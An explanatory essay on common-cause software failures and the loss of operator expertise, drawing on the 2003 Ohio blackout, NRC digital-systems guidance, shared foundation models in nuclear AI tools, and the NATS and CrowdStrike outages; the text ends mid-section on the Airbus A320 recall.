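# Shared software faults in critical infrastructure and the loss of operator expertise

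## Redundancy, common causes and the operator as backup

Power stations, electricity grids and aircraft rely on equipment that must keep working, so their designers install more than one system able to do the same job, which engineers call redundancy. Redundancy protects well against breakdowns that affect one system at a time, but much less well against common-cause failures, in which a single cause, such as a flaw in software that all the systems run, disables several of them together. Older texts often call these common-mode failures. The remaining backup is often a person in a control room, who can keep the plant or grid running by hand if they notice the failure and know how to work without the software.

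### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from northern Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Ontario, leaving 50 million people without power. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where it began, monitored its part of the grid through an energy management system, a set of computers that collect measurements from substations, display them, and sound an alarm when a line disconnects or a voltage crosses a limit. Nobody can follow thousands of changing values by eye, so operators rely largely on the alarms.

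The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (April 2004) reconstructs the afternoon minute by minute. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it until the buffers overflowed. At 14:41 the server that hosted the program failed. The report leaves open whether the cause was the stall, the backlog of data bound for remote terminals, or both. As designed, the system then moved everything on that server to a standby machine, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The standby failed 13 minutes later, at 14:54.

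Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff. They restarted the first server by 15:08, checked that every expected process was running, and concluded that they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not check with the control room, where operators had heard by telephone that some remote terminals were dead but did not yet realise that the alarms had stopped. An operator first told them at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, that nothing on his screens seemed to be updating and that he thought something was seriously wrong.

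By then FirstEnergy had lost three of its 345-kilovolt transmission lines, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, each after touching a tree. Their load shifted to the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis-Star line disconnected, and the failure began to cascade uncontrollably. According to the task force's modelling, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected could have averted the blackout, though the investigators thought it may already have been too late by 15:46.

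The software fault took about eight weeks to find. Mike Unum, a manager at the manufacturer, GE Energy, explained in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) that it was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. A coding mistake allowed two processes to write to the same data structure at the same time, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The writes could collide only within a window of milliseconds, so the engineers had to add delays to the program while feeding it alarms to reproduce the fault.

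Engineers call such a flaw a latent defect because it stays unnoticed in the design, software or data until particular conditions trigger it. Unum told The Register that the product had run for more than three million hours without showing this one, and he doubted that more testing would have caught it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International disagreed, arguing that the makers of critical systems were neglecting a large body of research on how to build robust software. The clean record was also weaker evidence than it sounds. GE Energy sent its correction to more than 100 utilities, and a hundred systems running day and night accumulate that many hours in about three and a half years.

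The software failure only partly explains the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the industry council that wrote the grid's reliability rules, expressly excluded "the alarm processor failed" from its list of causes and instead blamed what people and organisations had decided or neglected. FirstEnergy had neither kept its trees trimmed nor studied how close its area was to voltage collapse. It also had no procedure to ensure that its operators knew whether their monitoring tools were working.

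### Why copies of software fail together

The grid's basic safety rule at the time required operators to run the system with enough redundancy to survive the loss of any single element. After such a loss, they had 30 minutes to make the system ready to survive the next. FirstEnergy's system met this standard until 15:05. The rule works if a second loss is unlikely to follow soon after the first. But neglected trees had grown into the clearance beneath all three lines, and the task force called this the "common cause" of the outages. None of the lines was carrying more than its emergency rating when it failed, and the first was at only 44 per cent of that rating.

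Ordinary wear does not behave like that. Two pumps of the same make differ in their hours of running, the state of their bearings and the date of their last overhaul, so they seldom give out in the same hour. Engineers call failures of this kind random. The benefit of a second pump follows from the rule for joint probabilities:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

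Suppose each of two pumps fails on one demand in a thousand. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that the second pump fails when the first has failed is also one in a thousand, so both fail on one demand in a million.

Software does not wear out. A defect is in the program from the start, and the program fails when the conditions that trigger the defect arise. Two copies that start from the same state and receive the same input will produce the same output, whether it is right or wrong. The second factor in the formula is then close to one, and the pair fails about as often as a single copy would. A third copy adds almost nothing. Such failures are called systematic because they follow from the design, and every system built to that design is subject to them. Extra copies can still protect a system well against hardware faults, such as a burnt-out power supply or a broken disk, but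 they give hardly any protection against defects in the program they all run.

A race condition is in one respect an imperfect example, because it depends on timing and two copies running separately might not both have hit the same few milliseconds. But in Ohio the standby server took over the alarm program in its stalled condition, so the two machines shared the program's state as well as its code. Restarting the first server did not clear the fault; that took a shutdown and restart of the whole system early the next morning. FirstEnergy's staff had discussed a full restart at about 15:42 but decided against it, because it would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was already in trouble.

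The alternative is diversity, which means doing the same job with different designs, principles, software or people so that one flaw does not defeat them all. ADTmag's *Dont shoot the developer* (2004) suggested it for Ohio two months before the task force reported. It was not yet publicly known whether the main and backup monitoring ran the same software, but the article said that if they did, it went against common sense. A different program on the standby machine could not have inherited the stalled process. It would have had its own defects, and would have given protection only as long as they differed from those in the main program.

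In 1969 the American authorities asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-mode failures, and the design criteria of 1971 required applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in the systems that shut a reactor down. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides its staff when they review digital instrumentation and control, the computers, software and displays that measure a plant's state and actuate its equipment. The staff expect single random failures to happen during a plant's life, and the plant's basic design has to cope with them. But they hold that traditional design analysis cannot predict the likelihood of a common-cause failure from a latent defect, though engineers can still work out the consequences. They also accept that nobody can fully test a digital system, except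 for a few simple designs.

The regulators' older answer is defence in depth, successive layers of protection that must all fail before harm results. FirstEnergy's customers had several such layers: spare capacity in the lines, the alarms, the standby server, the operators, and the Midwest ISO, a regional coordinator that monitored the grid across many utilities. One software defect disabled the alarms and both servers. The coordinator failed for a separate reason. At midday an analyst there had switched off the automatic trigger of a program that estimates the state of the grid, to correct an error, and then went to lunch without switching it back on. The layers therefore failed together that afternoon partly through a shared cause and partly through bad luck and poor practice.

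### Errors that lean one way

The alarm program in Ohio stopped running. Other faulty software keeps running but is biased, meaning that its answers are wrong in the same direction each time, like the readings of a thermometer that is always two degrees low. The cause may be skewed data, a mistaken assumption or an unsuitable setting.

The task force came across several errors of the second kind:

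- **An assumption.** FirstEnergy calculated the summer emergency ratings of many lines as if a wind of 1.9 metres per second were cooling them. In parts of the Akron area that afternoon the wind was between 0 and 0.6 metres per second. A line with less cooling can safely carry less, so every rating worked out in this way was too high in still air.
- **Data.** Regional computer models understated how much reactive power customers' equipment was drawing. Reactive power is the component of alternating current that sustains voltage, and the models therefore made the grid look sturdier than it was.
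- **A setting.** FirstEnergy accepted voltages as low as 90 per cent of the nominal value. The investigators' analysis put the lowest suitable figure for the high-voltage network around Cleveland and Akron at 95 per cent. To anyone working to the company's limit, 92 per cent looked acceptable.

Some of these errors mattered more than others on the day. The generous wind assumption, for example, did not cause the first three lines to fail, since they hit trees while still within their ratings. But all the errors made conditions look safer than they were, and none would have set off an alarm.

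Two programs at the Midwest ISO show why it matters whether a wrong input causes a visible error. For a time, both used a model in which a disconnected line was still in service. The state estimator compared its model with measured flows. Because the two did not match, it failed to reach a solution, and an engineer looked for the reason. It took him a while to find it, partly because the operators assured him that the line was working. The other program monitored selected groups of lines for overloads. After FirstEnergy's first line failed at 15:05, it kept calculating as if that line were available, so it did not predict the overload that would follow the loss of the next one. Its output looked normal, so nobody had reason to question it.

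Some failures fall between a crash and a bias, because the display keeps running but stops updating. When FirstEnergy's two servers went down, the paper strip charts in the control room kept scrolling, and the pens drew a straight line at the last value they had received. For the first few minutes, such a line looks much like the chart of a very steady grid. The investigators found no sign that any operator had reported it, although the word "flatlining" appears in a telephone transcript from 15:01.

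Redundancy helps even less against a bias than against a crash. Comparing two channels that should agree will expose a random fault in either one. But if both use the same biased wind speed, they produce the same wrong rating, and people naturally take the agreement as confirmation. The NRC staff distinguish between software failures that prevent a safety function from working and those that activate equipment when it isn't needed. A bias can cause either kind, since an instrument that reads low may delay a protective action and one that reads high may start it needlessly.

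### The operator as a different kind of backup

Operators do not run the software, so the defect that passed from one server to the next in Ohio could not pass to them. They could also compare what they heard by telephone with what they saw, and become suspicious. The NRC guidance accordingly describes starting a protective action by hand as diverse from automatic initiation, subject to conditions that nuclear rules set out in some detail. Yet this backup can be lost in two ways, and both occurred in FirstEnergy's control room.

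An operator may see only what the faulty software shows. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP called FirstEnergy about a line between the two companies that had briefly disconnected. It called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarm and saw no problem. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times between 15:35 and 15:46 about voltage swings, finally warning that the plant was close to shutting itself down. As late as 15:56 FirstEnergy's staff thought that the trouble lay elsewhere: "AEP must have lost some major stuff." They had evidence from people who were not using their software, but trusted their own silent alarm system instead. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it did not flag.

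Better equipment would have made the mistake harder to make. FirstEnergy's control room lacked the wall map of the network that many others had, and its alarm system had no function to alert operators when it failed, although one was possible. Apart from the alarms, most of the energy management system was still collecting accurate measurements, so if the operators had known the alarms were dead, they could have checked the displays one by one. This would have been slow, because with both servers down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds.

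The backup is also lost if the operator does not know how to act without the software. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job, in normal conditions, and had never been through a major disturbance. The task force found that they had no simulator training and no formal preparation for recognising or handling an emergency. All of them held the industry's certificate, which covered basic operations but little about emergencies. The investigators described training that the operators had never received. They did not test for skill decay, the loss through disuse of an ability once held, which later studies have tried to measure, so it would be wrong to cite Ohio as a case of it.

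After the blackout, the industry council ordered at least five days of emergency training and drills a year for everyone who operated or monitored the grid in real time. The task force asked that operators and computer staff also learn to recognise when the automation was behaving abnormally, and that certification test whether people could cope with unforeseen situations as well as recall facts.

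Even a well-trained operator needs a way to act. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for cutting off demand in such an emergency. Only a few of the breakers that disconnect customers could be operated from the control room, and its plan relied on sending staff out to switch the rest. An operator first reported that the screens had stopped updating at 15:42. An operator who understood the whole situation at that moment would have had 24 minutes to shed 1,500 megawatts.

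## Tracing what separate systems share

FirstEnergy's computer staff could have confirmed at once that the main and standby servers in Ohio ran the same alarm program. Shared parts are harder to identify in products from different companies. These products may contain the same chip or open-source code, or send queries to the same AI model, and their sellers may not know it. To decide whether a plant's backups are separate, an engineer must therefore find out what each one contains or relies on and look for anything they share.

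### The regulator's three conditions

Redundant equipment in a reactor comes in divisions, separate sets of sensors, processors and wiring that can each do the job. The NRC staff's guidance on digital systems, revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19, treats redundant divisions as potentially vulnerable to common-cause failure if they have any one of the following:

1. identical requirements or designs;
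2. identical copies of software, or of logic developed with software tools;
3. dependencies that nobody has identified, unintended interactions, or emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that no part shows alone.

Two teams can write entirely different programs and still meet the first condition if both worked from the same specification. Suppose the specification wrongly states that pressure in a certain pipe can never rise faster than a given rate. Both programs may then reject an accurate reading of a faster rise as a sensor fault.

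The second condition is broad because the staff count as software both firmware (the program built into a device) and the logic that engineers write in a special language and then load onto a chip. The condition still applies to a plant that replaces a computer with a programmable chip if every division's chip has the same logic.

The third condition concerns links that nobody knows about, so engineers cannot verify it with a checklist. The staff worry most about systems that are interconnected or that share networks, controllers, power supplies or display stations. An upgrade can create such links by moving functions that used to run on separate devices onto one controller. Engineers look for these links by following every cable and data connection on the drawings, and by switching off the shared items one at a time on a test rig.

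The guidance also refers reviewers to NUREG/CR-6303, a method from 1994. The analyst assumes that a shared failure has happened in the reactor's protection system, without estimating how likely it was, and works out which parts of the design then need more diversity or another layer of defence.

### Internal and external failures

Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, argue that two kinds of common-cause failure need different treatment. Liu and Ma work at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, and Lane works at the NRC. In an internal failure, redundant digital trains fail together at the same job, as when two processors running the same program both fail to shut down a reactor. A train is a complete chain of equipment, for example from a sensor to a valve. In an external failure,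 one digital fault disables several plant components, systems, functions or operator actions, which need not resemble each other.

In Ohio, the loss of the alarm program on both servers was internal, and the flat strip charts and slow screens that followed were external.

The distinction matters for a plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely an accident is by combining the chances that equipment and people will fail. The usual formulas for common-cause failure assign some fraction of failures to a whole group of similar components, such as four pumps, and do not suit a fault that freezes a valve controller and also blanks a display, preventing an operator from taking a step in the emergency procedure. Liu and colleagues recommend modeling that dependency explicitly or, where this is impractical, testing how much a pessimistic assumption changes the result.

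An engineer tracing shared parts has to work in two directions. Starting from a function and working down to its parts reveals duplicates that share a component. The engineer will find that a display and an emergency procedure depend on the same controller only by starting from the controller and working up to everything that uses it.

Records of past failures are of limited help in tracing shared systems. In the American industry's own event database, Liu and colleagues found 636 probable digital failures between 1997 and 2023. Slightly more than half involved radiation monitors or the plant process computer. They caution that a frequent failure is not necessarily a dangerous one, and that much depends on whether it affected a safety function or what operators could see. The cause was unknown for 433 of the 489 events that involved hardware and for 109 of the 178 that involved software.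 The records also do not consistently identify the device, so an analyst often cannot look up whether failures at two plants occurred in the same model of controller, and the evidence of sharing has to come from design documents and tests.

### Eight layers to check

The engineer starts with a function, such as keeping water flowing to the reactor, and lists everything the plant relies on if the normal equipment fails. The list should include people and written procedures. For each item, the engineer records the origin and version of eight layers, then looks for entries that appear more than once. The engineer then assumes that the repeated part is faulty, crosses out everything that depends on it, and checks what remains.

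| Layer | Document that can reveal sharing | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Each product's specification, and any older text it copies | Give both products a situation that the specification leaves out |
| Code libraries | Software bill of materials | Scan the installed files and compare their digital fingerprints |
| Hardware platform | Hardware bill of materials | Open the devices and read the markings on chips and boards |
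| Default settings | Settings exported from each system, beside the factory values | Reset a spare unit and list the values that match those in service |
| Update channel | Maintenance contracts and release notes | Log where each device fetches its updates |
| Training data | The vendor's list of data sources | Ask both products about a document with a known error in it |
| Foundation model | The contract and the vendor's list of suppliers | Put unusual questions to both products and compare the wrong answers |
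| Vendor's staff | Names and employers in the design and review records | None; the engineer has to ask |

Customers introduce some shared settings themselves. FirstEnergy chose its own lower voltage limit of 90 per cent, and would presumably have entered the same figure in a second monitoring system from another company. Other shared settings come from the vendor, whose factory defaults remain in every installation where nobody changes them. Comparing the systems' exported settings will reveal both kinds.

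Updates link machines that have no other connection. GE Energy's fix for the Ohio bug went to more than 100 utilities, and a faulty fix sent by the same route could have reached all of them. Products from competing vendors can also share an update channel, for instance if they run on the same operating system and install its patches as they are released.

The last layer is the people who work on the products, and it is easy to overlook because the products don't show who worked on them. Engineers change employers, and competing vendors hire the same contractors. If a specialist designed the self-test for one product and later reviewed a rival's, both tests may omit the same case.

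Shared wrong answers are better evidence than shared right ones that two AI products have something in common, because good systems will agree on most questions anyway. A single shared mistake proves little, since a badly worded question can mislead unrelated models. The engineer needs to test many questions and find that the products make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Researchers have measured this excess agreement between models from different vendors.

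### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, including those the vendor took from open-source projects or bought from others. A hardware bill of materials lists a device's physical parts and their firmware. These lists help identify what separate systems share, because few vendors make everything themselves. If two controllers from different companies both contain version 2.1 of the same communications library, searching their lists for the library's name will show this in seconds, while comparing the companies' brochures would not.

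De Peralta and Hutton of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, are studying how to apply such lists to advanced reactors. Their presentation, *Use of AI/ML to Assess Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026), warns that diversity of vendors "is no guarantee of diversity and may hide" problems of common-cause failure. The second part of the warning is more troubling, because operators who would worry about a common design in two identical controllers may not look for one in controllers of different brands.

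A rule from computer science, usually traced to Leslie Lamport's 1982 work on the "Byzantine generals" problem, illustrates the danger of shared components. A system whose members must agree on a value needs 3*n* + 1 members to tolerate *n* that report false information, so four sensors can tolerate one bad sensor. But if two of the four contain the same flawed chip, one flaw produces two bad sensors. The rule would then require seven sensors, though the system will still look safe to anyone who counts four different labels.

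Vendors and designers often withhold the lists of what their devices contain because they regard them as proprietary or as a competitive advantage. Others then have to reconstruct the contents of standard devices, sometimes repeating work that someone else has done. De Peralta and Hutton point out that without the lists, even experts may be unable to see what a device contains, so the risk remains uncertain however carefully they analyse the design.

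The two researchers want to use language models and other machine learning to extract and compare the lists automatically. By April 2026 they had met reactor developers and utilities and drafted confidentiality agreements, but most of the analysis was still to come. Their warning is the premise of the project, and they have no survey showing how many differently branded nuclear devices contain the same parts. The premise is still sound, because firms that sell under different brands can buy the same chip.

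Even a complete list of software components will not show a shared specification or setting. It can also raise false alarms, because two products may contain the same library but use it only for printing reports. Someone who understands the equipment has to decide whether a shared component matters to its function.

### AI tools in the American fleet

Many vendors build their own products on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, as reporting that by late 2026 nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had received an offer that year to bring AI into their operations, and that most had accepted. The figure counts reactors with access and doesn't measure how many people use the tools or how much they trust them.

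The widest offer came in August from Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company. Its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, is open to commercial plants that belong to the industry's three main bodies, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute, all of which helped to develop it. Workers ask a question in plain language and get an answer that cites the source records. One assistant searches general industry knowledge and another searches accounts of past events at plants. Both had been through a six-month trial that included Constellation Energy, which runs about a quarter of the fleet. A third assistant, for troubleshooting, was in development and due to be tried before the end of the year.

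Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes how NIVA combines models trained on public NRC documents with the industry's private records. Some of those models, the FERMI family, convert sentences into numbers so that a search can match them by meaning. These models only find text, so another model has to write the answer. Atomic Canyon did not name that model in its launch announcement, so anyone tracing shared parts would first need to ask which model it is.

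The other specialist is Nuclearn of Phoenix. ABC15's *Arizona utilities plan ahead for nuclear future* (2026) reports that its software is in more than 65 nuclear plants worldwide. *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, instead reports more than 65 partners in the United States, citing IEEE Spectrum. The second figure probably includes companies that run no reactor, since Nuclear Engineering International reports that Nuclearn has a partnership with the reactor designer NuScale.

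Most of this software handles paperwork, but some is beginning to deal with the equipment itself. In July Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor readings with operator logs, work orders and design documents to help engineers tell nuisance alarms from real problems. Several plants were already using it. The American Nuclear Society reports that a smaller firm, Blue Wave AI Labs, forecasts how close the fuel in boiling water reactors will come to its thermal limits.

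According to IT之家, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told IEEE Spectrum that AI would not make decisions about running a plant, in the short or long term, because of the regulation and risk involved. This is a vendor's forecast and does not replace a technical barrier. NRC guidance accepts one such barrier for safety equipment, a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction. With that device in place, an AI tool on the office network could read a pressure but could not send a command to a valve.

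The barrier does not protect against bad advice. If Equipment AI or a competing product wrongly classed a certain pattern as a nuisance, engineers at several plants might disregard the same warning, even though no software had operated a valve. This would be an external failure under Liu and colleagues' definition, which includes operator actions.

Information about what these products are built on is only partly public. Lauderdale's company downloaded 53 million pages from the NRC to train its models, as IT之家 reports. Those pages are public, so a competitor could train on them too. A nuclear assistant would be of little use without the regulator's documents, but an error in them could then reach both products. Other products rely on large technology companies. Southern Nuclear's assistants for maintenance teams run on Microsoft's Copilot, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at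 work*, and Westinghouse has joined its own AI to Google's cloud services. These examples don't show that the whole fleet runs on one model, but a utility that uses two of the products has good reason to ask both vendors what their products are built on.

### Who drafts and who checks a licence application

Before a company may build or run a reactor, it has to show the NRC why the design is safe, in thousands of pages of documents. NRC staff then check the company's case. The company and the NRC are meant to be separate layers of protection, and both are now starting to use AI tools.

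On the applicants' side, Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reported that Idaho National Laboratory planned to use a Microsoft tool to produce safety and analysis reports for construction and licence applications. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Bill Gates, founder of the reactor company TerraPower, said his firm uses AI to check its plans and designs and to help with NRC permits. On the reviewing side, Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an agreement with Atomic Canyon to automate parts of licence application reviews. The NRC is also adopting AI tools. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported that the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said at an NRC workshop that the tools must not compromise the "quality or independence" of its decisions.

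The AI Now Institute, a New York research group often critical of the AI industry, objects to treating licensing as just producing documents. It argues that engineers discover what is wrong with a design by building the safety case. A language model can write the text without that work, and can introduce small errors that look like competent prose.

Brad Fox, who co-founded Nuclearn, starts from nearly the opposite view. He told Nuclear Engineering International that early designers imagined plants with 300 or 400 staff, and that many sites now have 700 to 800 or more per reactor. He said the extra staff work in documentation, compliance and procedure writing, not safety or operations.

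Supporters of AI drafting respond to concerns about errors by saying that experts read every draft. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI may get a writer "between 70 and 90% of the way there", but that the expert must then review the result and is responsible for it. Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025) repeated remarks by Microsoft's Nelli Babayan that the company's drafting tool is made for people to refine what it produces. Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, went further and argued that AI can help both builders and regulators find gaps in a safety analysis.

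The dispute is over whether an expert who reads a finished draft finds as many errors as one who worked out the argument from the start. Harter's range is his estimate of how complete a draft is, not of how many of its mistakes a reader catches. The reader is also prone to automation bias and short of time. The US Energy Department wants to deploy reactors at least twice as fast by using AI in licensing and other stages, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. In a talk that 404 Media quoted, department official Rian Bahran described AI that carries out failure analyses "with minimal human intervention", though "with humans in the loop". Those phrases are hard to reconcile if the human is supposed to be an independent check.

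A laboratory could test the question by planting known errors in AI drafts, counting how many the reviewers find, and comparing them with colleagues who wrote the same sections themselves. Until someone does so, AI Now's objection seems stronger for analyses that establish whether a design is safe, and Fox's for forms and routine correspondence. The applicant and the regulator should in any case record which tool and model version worked on each section. If both used the same model, it might miss errors in review that it had introduced in drafting.

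### Three plants, two vendors, one model

Suppose one utility owns three plants. Plant A uses an alarm-sorting tool from vendor X, and plant B uses a similar tool from vendor Y. Plant C uses X's tool and has bought Y's for a second opinion. Neither vendor has told the utility that both products run on the same foundation model, F.

When a plant's records contain many old reports of faulty sensors, F tends to classify any slow rise in pressure as another sensor fault. One night a valve at plant C begins to leak, and the pressure downstream slowly rises. The plant nominally has seven chances to detect the leak.

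| What plant C counts on | What that depends on | Result if F is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor X's tool | F | Reports a sensor fault |
| Vendor Y's tool | F | Reports a sensor fault |
| A call to plant A's engineer, who consults X's tool | F | Probably confirms a sensor fault |
| A call to plant B's engineer, who consults Y's tool | F | Probably confirms a sensor fault |
| The written procedure, which Y's tool redrafted last year | F | May tell staff to recalibrate the sensor first |
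| A hard-wired alarm with a fixed limit | Its own sensor and relay | Sounds when the pressure reaches the limit |
| A field operator who reads a mechanical gauge | The gauge and the operator's knowledge | Shows the real pressure |

The first five protections amount to a single protection, which the bias defeats. Plant C has two others left against this flaw, and one of them, the hard-wired alarm, will act only when the leak has become serious. Buying Y's tool added almost no protection here. If each tool misses one real warning in 20, the buyer might have expected both to miss the same warning only one time in 400. If every miss comes from F, the pair still misses one in 20. A real pair of products would probably have a miss rate somewhere between these two.

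The result holds only for flaws in F. If vendor X's server breaks down, Y's tool and the engineer at plant B are both good backups. The utility therefore has to redraw the map for each shared layer. Moving Y's tool to a different foundation model would stop it from sharing this bias with X's tool, but wouldn't protect it from an error in an NRC document that both vendors use.

The map should also show what prompts the field operator to read the gauge. If the control room sends someone only when one of the tools recommends it, nobody will go when a shared fault keeps all the tools from doing so, and only the hard-wired alarm will be left.

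## What shared faults have done in service

The utility with three plants is hypothetical, but separate systems have failed together in practice. Since 2016 shared faults have stopped air traffic computers, office machines and solar farms, and have forced airlines to take thousands of airliners out of service for repair. Investigators or the manufacturer published an account of each failure. American nuclear plants have had no event as well known as these, but they must report significant failures to the NRC, so their record also includes failures that never made the news.

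### The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

To cross controlled airspace, an airline files a plan with the aircraft's type, speed and route. In Europe these plans go to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. Eurocontrol converts each plan to a standard format, adds extra waypoints (named points along the route) and forwards it to the countries concerned. At NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, a program then extracts the British part of the route for the controllers. NATS ran this program on two machines in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but both had the same hardware and software.

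At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. An independent panel reconstructed what followed in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the Civil Aviation Authority had commissioned:

1. The program found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace.
2. It then looked for the exit point, and could accept only a waypoint that was also in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, so the program rejected them.
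3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, abbreviated to DVL. Eurocontrol had added that one too, but the original plan also contained a DVL, which stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program treated the two as the same place.
4. The aircraft now appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived. The program classed the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that no false information would reach a controller.

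The second machine took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason. Both machines had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. The standby server in Ohio had inherited a process that was already stalled, whereas this machine was working normally until it processed the plan and made the same error.

NATS knew at once that the system had stopped, but not why. The program stopped again after every restart because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue. The message switch that fed the program deleted a plan only after the program had finished processing it. An on-call specialist tried to fix the problem from home, then needed about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS brought in the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, only after four hours. Its engineers understood how the switch and the program worked together, and by their own estimate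 they found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, nearly six hours after the failure, and the last flight restrictions ended at 18:03.

In the meantime, staff entered plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so. The CAA panel found no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure, because NATS cut traffic to a level its staff could handle. The resulting disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. NATS calculated that it would need around 200 more staff to replace 80 per cent of the program's capacity by hand, and the panel agreed that this was not justified.

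NATS had specified that the program must cope with duplicate names, but Frequentis Comsoft missed the requirement while writing the code. In June 2024, NATS learned from tests that the original 2018 program had contained a separate check that would have passed the Paris plan to a person and carried on with the next one. The manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021, and the new version lacked the check.

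Both companies argued that no reasonable test could have anticipated such an unusual flight. The panel was not convinced, and expected them to have tested a requirement that NATS itself had written. That seems right, since anyone testing that requirement had good reason to try duplicate names, even without foreseeing this route. The companies also explained that the second machine was mainly meant to protect against hardware failures, but many organisations that responded to the review had evidently expected it to do more.

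### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes the Falcon sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can track almost everything the computer does. An error there can crash the whole machine.

The company released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files of detection rules, which it regarded as data rather than code. It did not stage the release of these files, and customers received them even if they had chosen to run an older version of the sensor.

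CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, while the sensor supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in its last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The company's tests also used a wildcard there.

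On 19 July 2024 a new rule asked for a specific value in field 21. The program that checked new rules passed it because it relied on the same wrong definition as the rule, in which the sensor supplied 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the last value, it read memory past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The mistake had survived several layers of checking, partly because the tests avoided field 21.

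CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the update's release at 04:09 UTC and its withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The update affected only Windows machines that had a recent version of the sensor and were online during that period. A standby Windows server with the same sensor would have been no help if it was connected, as standby servers usually are. A spare that was switched off, or one running macOS or Linux, would have kept working.

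Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. The disruption was out of proportion to that share because many of the affected devices belonged to businesses that ran critical services.

Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had already crashed. Many crashed again at each start, before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine to give it a chance to download the file, preferably over a network cable, because a wired connection starts sooner than wifi. If this failed, someone had to start the machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M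 Windows devices* reported. If the disk was encrypted, staff might also have to find a recovery key. CrowdStrike published instructions for making USB drives that would do the repair, but someone still had to take a drive to each computer.

Automated repair methods followed on 22 July. By the evening of 24 July the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97 per cent of its level before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99 per cent. These percentages count all the company's Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back in service must have been lower. The number of sensors online normally varies by about one per cent from week to week, so the 29 July figure can't show exactly when the work was complete.

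CrowdStrike has since staged its rule updates as well, and customers can decide when and where to accept them.

### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

Aircraft in the A320 family have two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which convert commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to the French accident investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports the American investigators' preliminary findings that the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

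JetBlue's engineers identified the second ELAC as the cause and replaced it. That would have resolved an ordinary component failure, but on 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Radiation can change a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back, and designers normally add hardware or software to catch the error.

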